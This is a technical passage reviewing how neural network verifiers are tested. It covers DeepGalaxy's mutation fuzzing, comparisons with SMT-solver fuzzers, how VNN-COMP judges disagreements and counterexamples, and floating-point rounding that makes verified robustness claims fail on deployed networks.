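DeepGalaxy offers three selection rules. Random selection picks each case in the pool with equal probability. Recency-aware selection picks the case the loop added last. Mixed selection chooses at random between these two rules each time. Xie and Zhang do not give the odds, so the calculation below assumes the two rules are equally likely. It also assumes that each round produces one mutant and that no disagreement ends the run.

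A test case's depth is the number of mutations between it and the seed. Under recency-aware selection, each mutant is made from the previous one, so the mutant from round 100 has a depth of 100.

Under random selection, let d_n be the average depth of the mutant from round n, with d_0 = 0 for the seed. At the start of round n the pool holds n cases, and the new mutant is one step deeper than whichever the loop picks:

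d_n = 1 + (d_0 + d_1 + … + d_(n−1)) / n.

The first few values are 1, 1.5 and 1.83. Multiplying the equation by n and subtracting the previous round's equation gives d_n = d_(n−1) + 1/n. So d_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 for n = 100. The standard deviation is just under 2, so most mutants made around round 100 have between three and seven mutations.

The recursion for mixed selection combines the two:

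m_n = 1 + m_(n−1)/2 + (m_0 + m_1 + … + m_(n−1)) / 2n.

By the same subtraction, round n raises the average depth by 2(1 − 2^−n)/n, which soon becomes almost exactly 2/n. After n rounds, these increases add up to about 2H_n − 1.39, where H_n is the nth harmonic number. The total after 100 rounds is 9.0. The times in this table are based on 39.6 seconds per round, the average in Xie and Zhang's experiment.

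| Round | Time | Recency-aware depth | Mixed depth | Random depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes | 10 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 66 minutes | 100 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 11 hours | 1,000 | 13.6 | 7.5 |

So mixed selection is far from halfway between the other two. Each random pick returns the search to an earlier point in the pool, and with a fair coin this happens in half the rounds on average. Even if nine picks in ten were recency-aware, the depth after 100 rounds would average only about 29.

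Random selection also favours old cases, which is a less obvious weakness. Over 100 rounds, it picks the seed 5.2 times on average and the first mutant 4.2 times, but the mutant from round 50 only 0.7 times. Whenever the loop picks a descendant of the first mutant, that branch of the pool grows and is more likely to be picked again. On average, half the final pool descends from the first mutant, although the share varies widely between runs. If the first mutation made the region empty, about half the night's tests may check properties that are vacuously true. Recency-aware selection is worse in this respect, because every later case inherits the empty region unless another mutation undoes it.

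### When deep mutants help and when they hurt

If every step in a chain were Gaussian fuzzing of the same weight, the total noise after d steps would have a standard deviation of 0.5√d, because the variances of independent noise add. After 100 rounds, that would be 5 under recency-aware selection, 1.5 under mixed selection and 1.1 under random selection. First-layer weights in an MNIST network start out at around 0.05, so a standard deviation of 5 is about 100 times their initial size and would typically make the weight far larger than training would.

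This is the extreme case. DeepGalaxy has nine operators, and if it picks them with equal probability, only about 11 of 100 mutations are Gaussian. Its starting network has 44,700 weights. If each Gaussian mutation changed one weight, a hundred rounds would leave the network almost unchanged. If each changed every weight, the noise on each weight would reach about 1.7, still more than thirty times the weight's usual size.

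Some of the other operators make changes that build up over many rounds. A blocked neuron mostly stays blocked, whereas noise can cancel out. After 1,000 recency-aware rounds, blocking alone would have disabled roughly half of the 150 hidden neurons, if we ignore the few connections that weight shuffling restores.

The specification also drifts. About 22 of 100 mutations would add to or subtract from a constant. If each of these moves the robustness radius up or down by 0.05, starting from 0.1, then after 22 steps the radius is negative about a quarter of the time, which makes the region empty. When the radius grows instead, the region becomes so large that almost any network violates the property.

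Deeper test cases are more likely to expose bugs that require several conditions at once. For example, if a bug appears only after two particular operators have both been applied, a test case has a 17% chance of having gone through both at depth 5, a 41% chance at depth 9, and is nearly certain to have done so at depth 100. Very large weights may also trigger numerical code that ordinary networks don't, and they tend to make more neurons unstable, which forces a verifier to split more often.

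But a badly scrambled network usually changes its answer somewhere very close to the central image, so an attack finds a counterexample quickly and the proof code never runs. Large weights also magnify rounding differences between verifiers, which causes disagreements that don't come from logic errors. And a developer who receives a network with a hundred stacked mutations has to remove many of them to find the cause.

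For a short run, mixed or random selection therefore looks like the better default. Recency-aware selection makes more sense with frequent restarts, say every ten or twenty rounds. Starting from many different networks would probably help more than choosing among the three rules, because none of the rules can add a kind of layer that the seed network lacks.

### The experiment

Xie and Zhang tested fixed versions of the verifiers Marabou, ERAN and Neurify. Neurify propagates intervals and tightens them with linear relaxation. The seed was the small MNIST network and robustness property already described. They ran everything on an ordinary machine with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory.

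They reported five bugs:

| Verifier | Detected | Confirmed by developers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ERAN | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neurify | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The developers have not yet confirmed three of the bugs that Xie and Zhang reported to them. That doesn't mean the developers rejected them, but only two bugs, both in ERAN, are confirmed.

Those two are hard to interpret because Xie and Zhang describe none of the five bugs. They count crashes as bugs, so all five could be crashes. The experiment is good evidence that mutation can find faults in real verifiers, but not that any of the three verifiers ever reported a false property as true.

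Xie and Zhang cite 39.6 seconds per round as evidence that DeepGalaxy is efficient. Most of that time is spent running the verifiers, since changing some numbers in a small network takes a fraction of a second. Xie and Zhang note that ERAN is fast and Marabou relatively slow. At this speed, a tester can run about 91 rounds an hour, or 2,200 a day. They do not report how many rounds they ran, how many disagreements were false alarms, or how long it took to find the first bug.

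Xie and Zhang also do not report separate results for random, recency-aware and mixed selection, or for network and specification mutations. They do not compare their loop with a baseline, such as one that mutates the seed afresh every round so that every mutant has a depth of 1. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether keeping a pool is worthwhile.

Xie and Zhang also suggest that their selection approach favours test cases that reach unused code in a verifier. Nothing in the algorithm supports this, because its rules depend only on the order in which cases entered the pool. The selections would be the same even if the verifiers ran identical code every time.

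### Fuzzers for SMT solvers and model checkers

People who test older kinds of verifier have had far more success. One project that Xie and Zhang cite is Yinyang, a fuzzer for SMT solvers. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, report that in four months it found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two widely used solvers. Of those 45 bugs, 29 were soundness problems, and developers had fixed 41.

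Yinyang builds each test from two formulas that are both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. According to *Fusion*, a page of the tool's documentation, yinyang joins the formulas, introduces a new variable z that depends on one variable from each, and rewrites some occurrences of the old variables in terms of z. For instance, x > 0 and y < 0 are both satisfiable. Setting z = x + y allows the tool to replace x with z − y, giving z − y > 0 and y < 0. The new formula still has a solution, such as y = −1 and z = 0. If a solver answers "unsat", the tester therefore knows it is wrong without needing a second solver.

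MCFuzz, the other project they cite, tests software model checkers, which try to prove facts about ordinary programs. Zhang, Su and colleagues introduced it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in Software Model Checkers* (2019). They run a deterministic program, record which branches it reaches, and use that record as the correct answer when they query the model checker about those branches. They found 62 bugs in CPAchecker, CBMC and SeaHorn, and developers confirmed 58.

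DeepGalaxy has no source of correct answers comparable to MCFuzz's, even though Fuyuan Zhang co-wrote both. The MCFuzz method carries over only in part because a single run can settle a robustness property only by finding a counterexample.

*Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input Space Exploration* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) has the title closest to DeepGalaxy's. It presents Falcon, whose two dimensions are the formula and the solver's settings, whereas DeepGalaxy's are the network and the specification. Z3 had 574 settings and CVC4 had 457, far too many to try in every combination, and most have no effect on a given formula. Falcon handles this in two phases.

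It first determines which settings affect which operations. To do this, it runs the solver on the same formula repeatedly, changing one setting at a time, and checks whether the running time, the verdict or the code executed changes. In the second phase, it generates new formulas and varies only the relevant settings. A genetic algorithm keeps the combinations of settings that reach the most branches of the solver's code, recombines them and mutates the results. The search moves on after ten iterations in a row without a change in coverage, or after 100 offspring. If the solver answers "sat" for a formula under one combination and "unsat" under another, one of the answers must be wrong.

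Over six months, Falcon found 518 confirmed bugs, of which developers had fixed 469. Of the 518, 404 were crashes and 104 were wrong answers. More than 90% required changing at least one setting to trigger. Neural network verifiers also have settings. ERAN, for example, offers several abstract domains. Xie and Zhang leave mutating the configuration to future work, but Falcon's results suggest it might have been more productive to start there.

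Yao and colleagues also evaluated Falcon much more carefully. They ran it against two other fuzzers, STORM and OpFuzz, for 24 hours, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Falcon detected 38 more bugs than STORM and 44 more than OpFuzz, and it covered more lines of code than either. They also reported all the unfavourable outcomes. Developers rejected 77 of the 698 reports as invalid and marked 87 as duplicates. Falcon's algorithm saves each failure and keeps going, unlike DeepGalaxy's printed algorithm. It also compares the failing line or stack trace of each crash to avoid counting one bug many times.

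A fuzzer can find bugs without feedback from the solver, though. STORM treats solvers as black boxes, and *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) reports that it found 29 critical bugs in seven solvers. OpFuzz does little more than replace operators in a formula with others of a compatible type. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports 1,092 bugs filed by OpFuzz's developers in a year.

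The lack of feedback is therefore not enough to explain why DeepGalaxy found so few bugs. SMT solvers can answer many small formulas very quickly, so a fuzzer can waste many attempts and still find bugs, while each DeepGalaxy attempt takes 40 seconds. DeepGalaxy also began with one network and one property, whereas yinyang by default draws at random from a folder of benchmark formulas, as its *Basic usage* explains.

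### Steering the search

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of a program each input runs, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and mutates those further. Coverage guidance would be easy to add to DeepGalaxy but might not achieve much, because all of DeepGalaxy's mutants have the same layers, and a verifier multiplies matrices with the same lines of code whatever numbers they contain. Coverage would become useful if the mutations also changed layers or settings.

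A measure of how hard a test case is might guide the search better, and Troxell and colleagues define several. One is the gap between the smallest margin found by sampling and the lower bound from plain interval arithmetic, divided by the absolute value of that margin. In the running example, the smallest margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is −0.5, so the measure is 2. It is at least 200,000 for 16 of the 90 test cases in a standard MNIST benchmark. Another measure is the fraction of neurons that interval bounds cannot show to be stable, which is one half in the running example.

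Maximising such numbers would fill the pool with test cases that time out. A more promising goal is a property that is only just false. In the running example, widening the radius from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the minimum of y from 0.5 to 0.1, and the radius of 1.01 used earlier takes it just below zero. A guided loop could keep each mutant that brings the sampled margin closer to zero, then create one that takes it just below zero. DeepGalaxy keeps every mutant that causes no disagreement, including those that move the margin away from zero. Li and Nguyen's ReluSplitter uses computed ranges to choose its changes, but it doesn't use a verifier's response to decide what to try next.

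Nobody seems to have published a feedback-guided fuzzer for a complete neural network verifier. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three verifiers using a fixed set of test cases with planted counterexamples. Many guided fuzzers test the networks themselves, looking for inputs that a network misclassifies and usually measuring which neurons each input activates. Even for these fuzzers, *FuzzInsight* (2026) finds little evidence on how the starting inputs and coverage measure together affect the results.

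The closest work to the missing fuzzer covers one part of one verifier, VERAPAK, which searches for counterexamples by partitioning the input region into boxes and passing them to other tools. If the partitioning code lost a box, VERAPAK could report that a property holds without examining the whole region. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved that a mathematical model of this code loses no part of the region, then tested the real Python code with Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer, in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*.

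Davis and colleagues slide, stretch and shrink a region but never let a lower limit exceed an upper one, so they waste no tests on empty regions. After each cut, the test checks that the code has produced the right number of boxes (16 for a rectangle cut into four along each side), that every box is valid and lies inside the original region, that no two overlap, and that their volumes add up to the original volume. These checks need no second verifier. Davis and colleagues found no violation in 100,000 generated inputs for each function they tested. DeepGalaxy would need about 46 days to run 100,000 rounds.

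A lack of failures is reassuring only if the tests were capable of detecting bugs. Davis and colleagues show that their regions were varied, with random pairs overlapping by less than 20% on average in each dimension. They do not report planting faults in the code to see whether the checks caught them, which would have been a more direct test. The volume check may be weak on images. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a box with 784 sides of length 0.9 has a volume of about 10^−36, and under the rounding tolerance they describe, any two volumes below 0.00001 count as equal. The check on the number of boxes would still catch a missing box, but a box with slightly wrong sides could go undetected.

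## Deciding which verifier is wrong when their answers differ

DeepGalaxy's loop stops when verifiers return different verdicts on the same test case, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which verifier has the bug. Xie and Zhang go by the majority and consider a verifier faulty if its answer differs from those of all the others.

### Going by the majority

This rule can flag a correct verifier as wrong, as the running example shows. The network is y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), and the property to verify, that y > 0 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5, is true. Suppose a tester runs three correct verifiers on it. A constraint solver and a DeepPoly tool both return "holds". The third tool uses plain intervals, which are too loose here, and returns "unknown". The rule flags this tool because its answer differs from the other two. If the tester swaps the constraint solver for another interval tool, the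 answers become "unknown", "unknown" and "holds", and the rule flags the DeepPoly tool, the only one that proved the property.

The obvious fix is to compare only "holds" with "violated" and treat every other result as an abstention. But with three verifiers, a single abstention leaves two, and if those two disagree, there is no majority. Xie and Zhang do not say whether they used this fix.

The organisers of VNN-COMP had the same problem in 2021, when tools did not yet have to supply counterexamples. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes two ways of judging a disagreement. One was a majority vote. The other, odd-one-out, counted a result as wrong only if a single tool differed from all the rest. Under odd-one-out, the organisers ignored the instance if at least two tools gave each answer or if only two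 had finished. The choice of method could affect third place, where ERAN and another verifier, OVAL, were less than a point apart under one way of measuring start-up time. The organisers gave both tools third place and admitted that a mismatching tool might have been right.

Odd-one-out is more cautious than voting, but it can't catch an error that two tools share. The published results attributed 14 mismatches to the verifier Debona and none to VeriNet, which Debona was forked from. This doesn't show that related tools fail separately, because if both had returned the same wrong verdict, the organisers would have ignored the instance or, if only one other tool had finished, blamed that tool.

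The following year's results, reported in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), contain a probable example of a shared error. On one image benchmark, the tools CGDTest and VERAPAK each got credit for 71 "holds" verdicts and a penalty for one wrong answer. Three other tools each found exactly one violation. CGDTest and VERAPAK therefore very probably both returned "holds" for the same false property, an error that the odd-one-out rule would not have penalized.

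### Running the network on the counterexample

Elsaleh and Katz (2023), in *DelBugV*, settle disagreements between two verifiers by checking the counterexample. When one verifier returns "holds" and the other "violated", the tester checks that the counterexample lies in the allowed input region, then runs the network on it to see whether the output breaks the output condition. If the counterexample passes both checks, the property is false, and every verifier that returned "holds" is unsound on this test case, however many there are. If it fails either check, the verifier that returned "violated" has supplied an invalid counterexample. At least one verifier is therefore wrong whenever they disagree this way, except in cases so close to the boundary that rounding decides them.

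An invalid counterexample does not settle whether the property is true. For the running example, a verifier might return "violated" with x = 1.4 as the counterexample. This counterexample is invalid because y = 0.6 there, and the property is true. If the weight were −3.1 instead of −2, the same counterexample would still be invalid, because y would be 1.4 − 3.1 × 0.4 = 0.16. But the property would be false, because y would be −0.05 at x = 1.5.

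After finding the faulty verifier, Elsaleh and Katz use the remaining one as the oracle. This is reasonable, at least for that test case, when the counterexample was valid. An invalid counterexample, however, doesn't show that the remaining verifier is correct. On the changed network, a verifier that leaves the constant out of its DeepPoly line would wrongly return "holds", so if the other verifier returned an invalid counterexample, both would be wrong.

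Agate's results in the 2026 competition probably include both correct verdicts with bad counterexamples and verdicts that were wrong. Ladner and colleagues report that on a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, the best tools proved 45 properties and refuted the other 17. Agate got 17 penalties and no credit there, so it very probably found the 17 real violations before the bug in its output code corrupted the counterexamples. On cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks, Agate got 18 penalties, but other tools confirmed violations in only 12 of the 21 instances, so at least six of Agate's claimed violations had no support from any other tool.

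An invalid counterexample can still be the starting point for an attack. From x = 1.4 on the changed network, increasing x lowers y until it becomes negative, so a short search finds a valid counterexample. If the search fails, the property remains undecided.

The check should also be independent of the verifier that supplied the input. In 2026, some tools omitted the network's output from their counterexample files or gave one that differed from the organisers' result. The organisers discarded all the supplied outputs and ran the inputs through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. A tester should likewise run the original network file, because a parsing error in the verifier's internal copy could make both the verdict and the check wrong.

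Once the tester has checked every counterexample, the meaning of each result depends on whether any of them was valid:

| Result from a verifier | At least one valid counterexample exists | Nobody has a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Unsound on this test case | Unrefuted, but not confirmed |
| Violated, valid counterexample | Correct | Cannot occur |
| Violated, invalid counterexample | Right verdict, wrong counterexample | Wrong counterexample, verdict undecided |
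| Unknown | No wrong verdict | No wrong verdict |
| Timeout | No wrong verdict | No wrong verdict |
| Crash | A bug, but no wrong verdict | A bug, but no wrong verdict |

An "unknown" result is not evidence that another verifier is wrong, and DelBugV also excludes errors and timeouts from comparison. "Unknown" may still deserve a bug report if the developers describe their verifier as complete and it stopped before the time limit.

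### VNN-COMP's burden of proof

In 2022, the competition replaced its 2021 methods with a similar check. Müller and colleagues write that when tools disagree, the tool claiming a violation must prove it, and the organisers accept its claim if and only if it produces a valid counterexample. A tool can meet this requirement because one input is enough to prove a violation. The organisers also made counterexample files mandatory.

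The new files soon helped identify incorrect results from CGDTest. This tool looks for counterexamples by gradient descent, and it often returned "holds" for properties that other tools could refute. The organisers counted 41 of its results as incorrect, but it still finished fifth of eleven, ahead of Marabou.

But the rule can penalise a correct verdict. In one 2022 instance, alpha-beta-CROWN returned "violated" and CGDTest returned "holds". The competition version of alpha-beta-CROWN had not saved its counterexample to disk, so the organisers penalised it. Its developers produced the counterexample after the scoring, which proved that the property was violated.

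A similar problem arose two years later, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). NeuralSAT and another verifier, CORA, correctly identified true and false properties but lost points because their results were in a slightly different format from the one the scoring program expected. The developers hadn't noticed the problem at submission because the organisers ran the full scoring program only afterwards. The organisers planned to run it at submission in future and to score unreadable results as errors worth 0 points.

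When looking for bugs, a tester should put missing or unreadable counterexamples in their own category, and should ask for the file again or rerun the verifier before deciding anything. The competition's published totals are less precise, because even in 2026 the organisers listed incorrect results and missing counterexamples under one heading.

The rule also counts a "holds" verdict as correct if nobody refutes it. On the 2026 cGAN benchmark, SobolBox got credit for nine "holds" verdicts, the most of any tool, while Alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and the runner-up, Vibecheck, got eight each. Nobody refuted SobolBox's nine, but its developer describes such verdicts as unsound. A tester shouldn't record them as confirmed, even though a competition has to award points somehow.

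### When verifiers are wrong together

Suppose verifiers A and B compute their bounds with the same library, which contains the DeepPoly line with the missing constant, while verifier C uses its own, correct code. On the network with the weight −3.1, A and B return "holds", and C returns "violated" with x = 1.5. A tester who goes by the majority would blame C, but running the network on x = 1.5 shows that the property is violated and C is right. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT similarly shared the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both use.

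The check works here because C found a counterexample. If C used plain intervals, it would get a lower bound of −1.05 and return "unknown". The tester would then have two matching proofs of a false property and no disagreement to investigate.

A shared library can make verifiers much more likely to be wrong together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three verifiers wrongly returns "holds" for 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together on about 0.03% of those properties. If two of them share a library that causes half of their errors, the figure rises to about 0.5%, roughly 17 times as high. Adding more verifiers built on the same library would make the majority larger without making it much more reliable.

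Verifiers with no code in common can still share a mathematical error. Müller and colleagues note that CROWN, the method at the core of alpha-beta-CROWN, is mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly. A mistake in the method could appear in programs written by different teams. By 2021, Marabou had also adopted DeepPoly to tighten its bounds, so it overlapped with ERAN, which uses DeepPoly too, even though Marabou is a constraint solver and ERAN uses abstract interpretation. Xie and Zhang compared these two verifiers and a third, but the version of Marabou they tested may not have included DeepPoly.

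Verifiers can also share an assumption about the computer that will run the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* reports that every verifier tested was vulnerable to networks built to exploit details of the deployment environment, such as the order of floating-point operations. Comparing those verifiers' answers would not have revealed the shared mistake.

### Choosing verifiers that fail differently

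A tester can reduce the risk by combining verifiers of different designs, such as a constraint solver, a zonotope tool and a bound-propagation tool. The names of the designs aren't enough, as Marabou's use of DeepPoly shows, so the tester also needs a record of what each verifier depends on. The competition reports supply much of this information:

| Shared part | Some verifiers that have used it |
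|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds | alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple |
| VeriNet's code | VeriNet, Debona |
| DeepPoly or the equivalent CROWN method | ERAN, Marabou, alpha-beta-CROWN, SuperSimple |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver | Marabou, ERAN, alpha-beta-CROWN, Venus, Debona |

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal verifier entered in 2026 as a baseline. It runs an attack and then calls auto_LiRPA, a library that alpha-beta-CROWN also uses. Agreement between the two verifiers may help rule out a bug in alpha-beta-CROWN's branching code, but it does little to rule out one in auto_LiRPA.

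The record of dependencies should cover each run, because a verifier may not use all of them every time. In 2022, alpha-beta-CROWN needed Gurobi only for one MNIST benchmark and CPLEX, another commercial solver, for a different one. Where a dependency is optional, the tester can run the same verifier with and without it. Marabou could run without Gurobi that year, so different answers from its two configurations would have suggested a fault in the solver or the code connecting it to Marabou. This comparison is worthwhile because Marabou's false proofs on vision transformers came from its use of an external solver.

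Difficult test cases are the hardest to check with a diverse set of verifiers, because few verifiers can solve them. The three best tools in 2022 all combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. On that year's Carvana benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN returned "holds" 39 times, MN-BaB 19 times and VeriNet 3 times, and no other tool solved any instance. At least 17 of the "holds" verdicts therefore came from alpha-beta-CROWN alone.

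Nobody found a counterexample to any of those 17 properties, so differential testing cannot show whether they hold. All 17 proofs may well be correct, but the results would have been the same if a bug had made alpha-beta-CROWN wrongly prove one of the properties. In its description of a benchmark for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the alpha-beta-CROWN team notes that it is hard to tell whether a claim is sound when no verifier can falsify the property.

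### Adding an attack

When only one verifier returns an answer, the tester can also run a strong adversarial attack. If the attack finds a valid counterexample, every "holds" verdict is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't show that the property holds. Unlike a second verifier, an attack doesn't need to compute bounds, so it can be independent of the code most likely to contain a soundness bug.

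Its strength depends heavily on how it searches. On the network with the weight −3.1, y is zero or less only when x is at least about 1.476, which is 2.4% of the region. Twenty random samples would miss all the counterexamples about 62% of the time. A gradient attack that starts to the right of 1 moves towards 1.5 and finds one. An attack that starts to the left of 1, where y = x, moves to 0.5 and stops there without finding one. Half the starting points fail, but ten random starts would all fail only about once in a thousand attempts.

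The success of attacks on real networks varies at least as much. DNNF, a 2021 entrant, only searched for counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, it found 41 violations, while the best verifiers found 47. On a benchmark of small colour images, it found only 2, while OVAL, which runs a different attack as part of verification, found 53. If DNNF had been the only extra voter on the image benchmark, wrong "holds" answers would almost always have gone undetected.

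A tester should use several attacks, preferably including some that the verifiers don't already run, and start each from many points. Even then, a failed attack should not count as a vote for "holds", since the attacks built into the verifiers missed most of the counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted.

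## Telling a bug from a rounding error

Running the network on a counterexample settles most disagreements between verifiers, but not when the output is so close to the threshold that rounding determines which side it falls on. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of binary digits (24 in single precision, or about seven decimal digits, and 53 in double precision). A proof about the real-number function can therefore be correct even though the program a user runs violates the property.

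### Sums that depend on their order

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double precision. Adding from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 needs 54 binary digits and rounds back to 2^53. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 1.

The running example, y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) for x from 0.5 to 1.5, needs no rounding in single precision. But suppose we add 2^24 to the first hidden neuron's output and subtract it again at the end. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so y > 0 still holds. In single precision, representable numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so at x = 0.5 the sum rounds back to 2^24. The subtraction then leaves 0, and the property fails. A program that cancels the two constants first gets 0.5.

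The network file doesn't determine which of these programs is right, because the ONNX format does not fix the order of operations, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out. According to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations up to a tolerance, deployed systems give varying results because they add up long sums in different orders, merge several operations into one routine, and schedule work differently from run to run.

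### Refuting a complete verifier

The first systematic demonstration was *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), presented at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2021. Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a robustness question into an optimisation problem for Gurobi, which works in double precision.

They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it. Then they used MIPVerify to find the allowed image with nearly the lowest margin, and nudged its pixels by tiny random amounts, staying inside the region, until PyTorch misclassified it. They tried 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, on five of PyTorch's routines for convolution:

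| Convolution routine | MNIST claims refuted, of 32 | CIFAR-10 claims refuted, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of the 320 attempts produced refutations. Winograd convolution is faster than the other routines and has larger rounding errors, which fits its higher number of refutations. The total doesn't estimate how often MIPVerify's ordinary claims fail, since Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove.

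Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the MNIST images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 originals and none of the darkened versions, so its loose bounds prevented the false claims that MIPVerify produced. But when they could also design the network, they got a false claim from CROWN too. They reject the precaution of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the error can exceed any margin chosen in advance.

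Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) measured how well loose bounds protect an ordinary network against false certificates caused by rounding. He tested a certifier that computes a limit L on how fast the margin between classes can change, and accepts an image if its margin is greater than L times the radius. The certifier has a machine-checked correctness proof and uses exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

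Murray found false certificates for all three single-precision networks he tried, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, he attacked every certified test image and found none. He then altered the MNIST network by adding large constants that cancel on paper, much as in the running example above. Its accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

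So rounding is a small problem for naturally trained networks in single precision and a serious one for networks from an untrusted source.

### Sound for real numbers, unsound for the deployed network

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, distinguishes two guarantees that are often both called "soundness". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, even though the verifier calculates in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed program outputs.

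Verifiers usually get theoretical soundness from directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. An example from the paper's proofs, put into single precision, shows why the resulting bounds can still miss the deployed program's output. The exact sum of 16,777,216 and three copies of 1.25 is 16,777,219.75. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets 3.75, then the interval from 16,777,218 to 16,777,220, which contains the exact sum. A program that starts with the large number rounds up at each step and outputs 16,777,222, which is outside the interval.

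The paper proves that interval arithmetic gives bounds that contain the program's result if the verifier follows the same order of operations as the program. But that order is seldom available to the verifier.

The paper's test networks exploit details of the deployment environment, so they behave normally on one system and differently on another without any special input. The researchers compared each verifier's bounds with what the deployed network computed, and every verifier failed on at least two of the attacks. These failures show that the bounds are not guaranteed to hold for a deployed network. Because someone has to build such a network on purpose, they don't show how often the bounds fail for ordinary networks.

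### Verifiers that control their own rounding

PyRAT is one of the few competition verifiers that use directed rounding. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) defines the tool's soundness with respect to real arithmetic, so a sound result is a claim about the network computed with real numbers. The sound mode runs only on a CPU, and users can switch it off for speed. PyRAT's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* claimed floating-point soundness without restriction, while its 2026 entry (in the report by Ladner and colleagues) limits the claim to the CPU. PyRAT's team chose a machine with a GPU in 2026, so anyone relying on one of its proofs needs to know which mode produced it.

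In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot also tried to get directed rounding on a graphics card. Their solver, JET, gives every neuron a range and narrows the ranges both forward from the input region and backward from the output condition. When the narrowing stalls, JET splits the input region in two.

JET was compared with four verifiers on nine test cases from SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark with known answers, with a five-minute limit each and all adversarial attacks switched off. JET, NeuralSAT and Marabou found counterexamples in two cases. Alpha-beta-CROWN returned "holds" for both on a CPU and for one on a GPU. PyRAT returned "holds" for both on a GPU. In its sound mode, PyRAT gave no wrong answers but timed out on eight of the nine cases.

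Rounding is a plausible cause because this benchmark is extremely sensitive to it. Its networks encode logic puzzles, and a counterexample can exist only where every input is exactly 0 or 1. The running example is similarly sensitive if a violation is defined as y ≤ 0.5, since only x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 meet that condition. If the lower bound is too high in even its last digit, the verifier rules out both points and reports "holds" instead of "violated". But Tsao and Talbot report no run that separates rounding from other faults. With its attacks on, alpha-beta-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, so the attacks may have been hiding the problem.

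JET also gave no wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that it is sound. It solved only the two cases that have counterexamples and never returned "holds", the only verdict that could have been unsound.

Fewer images can be certified when the guarantee also covers the deployed program's rounding. Murray's method bounds how far the floating-point output can drift from the exact one and requires that much extra margin. On MNIST, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified falls only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if he first measures the network's actual errors in higher precision. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the share is 0.02% with the single-precision mode of GPUPoly, ERAN's version for graphics cards.

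A general software verifier can instead check the floating-point code itself. Without a model of the mathematical library, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones on the 912 programs in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. It ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

### The 2026 validation rule

The competition has to score counterexamples despite all this. In 2025 the organisers published two sets of results, one of which allowed a tolerance of 0.000001, because the same counterexample gave different outputs on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie in the specified region with no tolerance at all. The organisers then run the network on it in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a processor and compare the output with the specification:

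| Input | Output in the reference run | Score for "violated" | Effect on tools that returned "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Breaks the property exactly | Full points | Proves them wrong |
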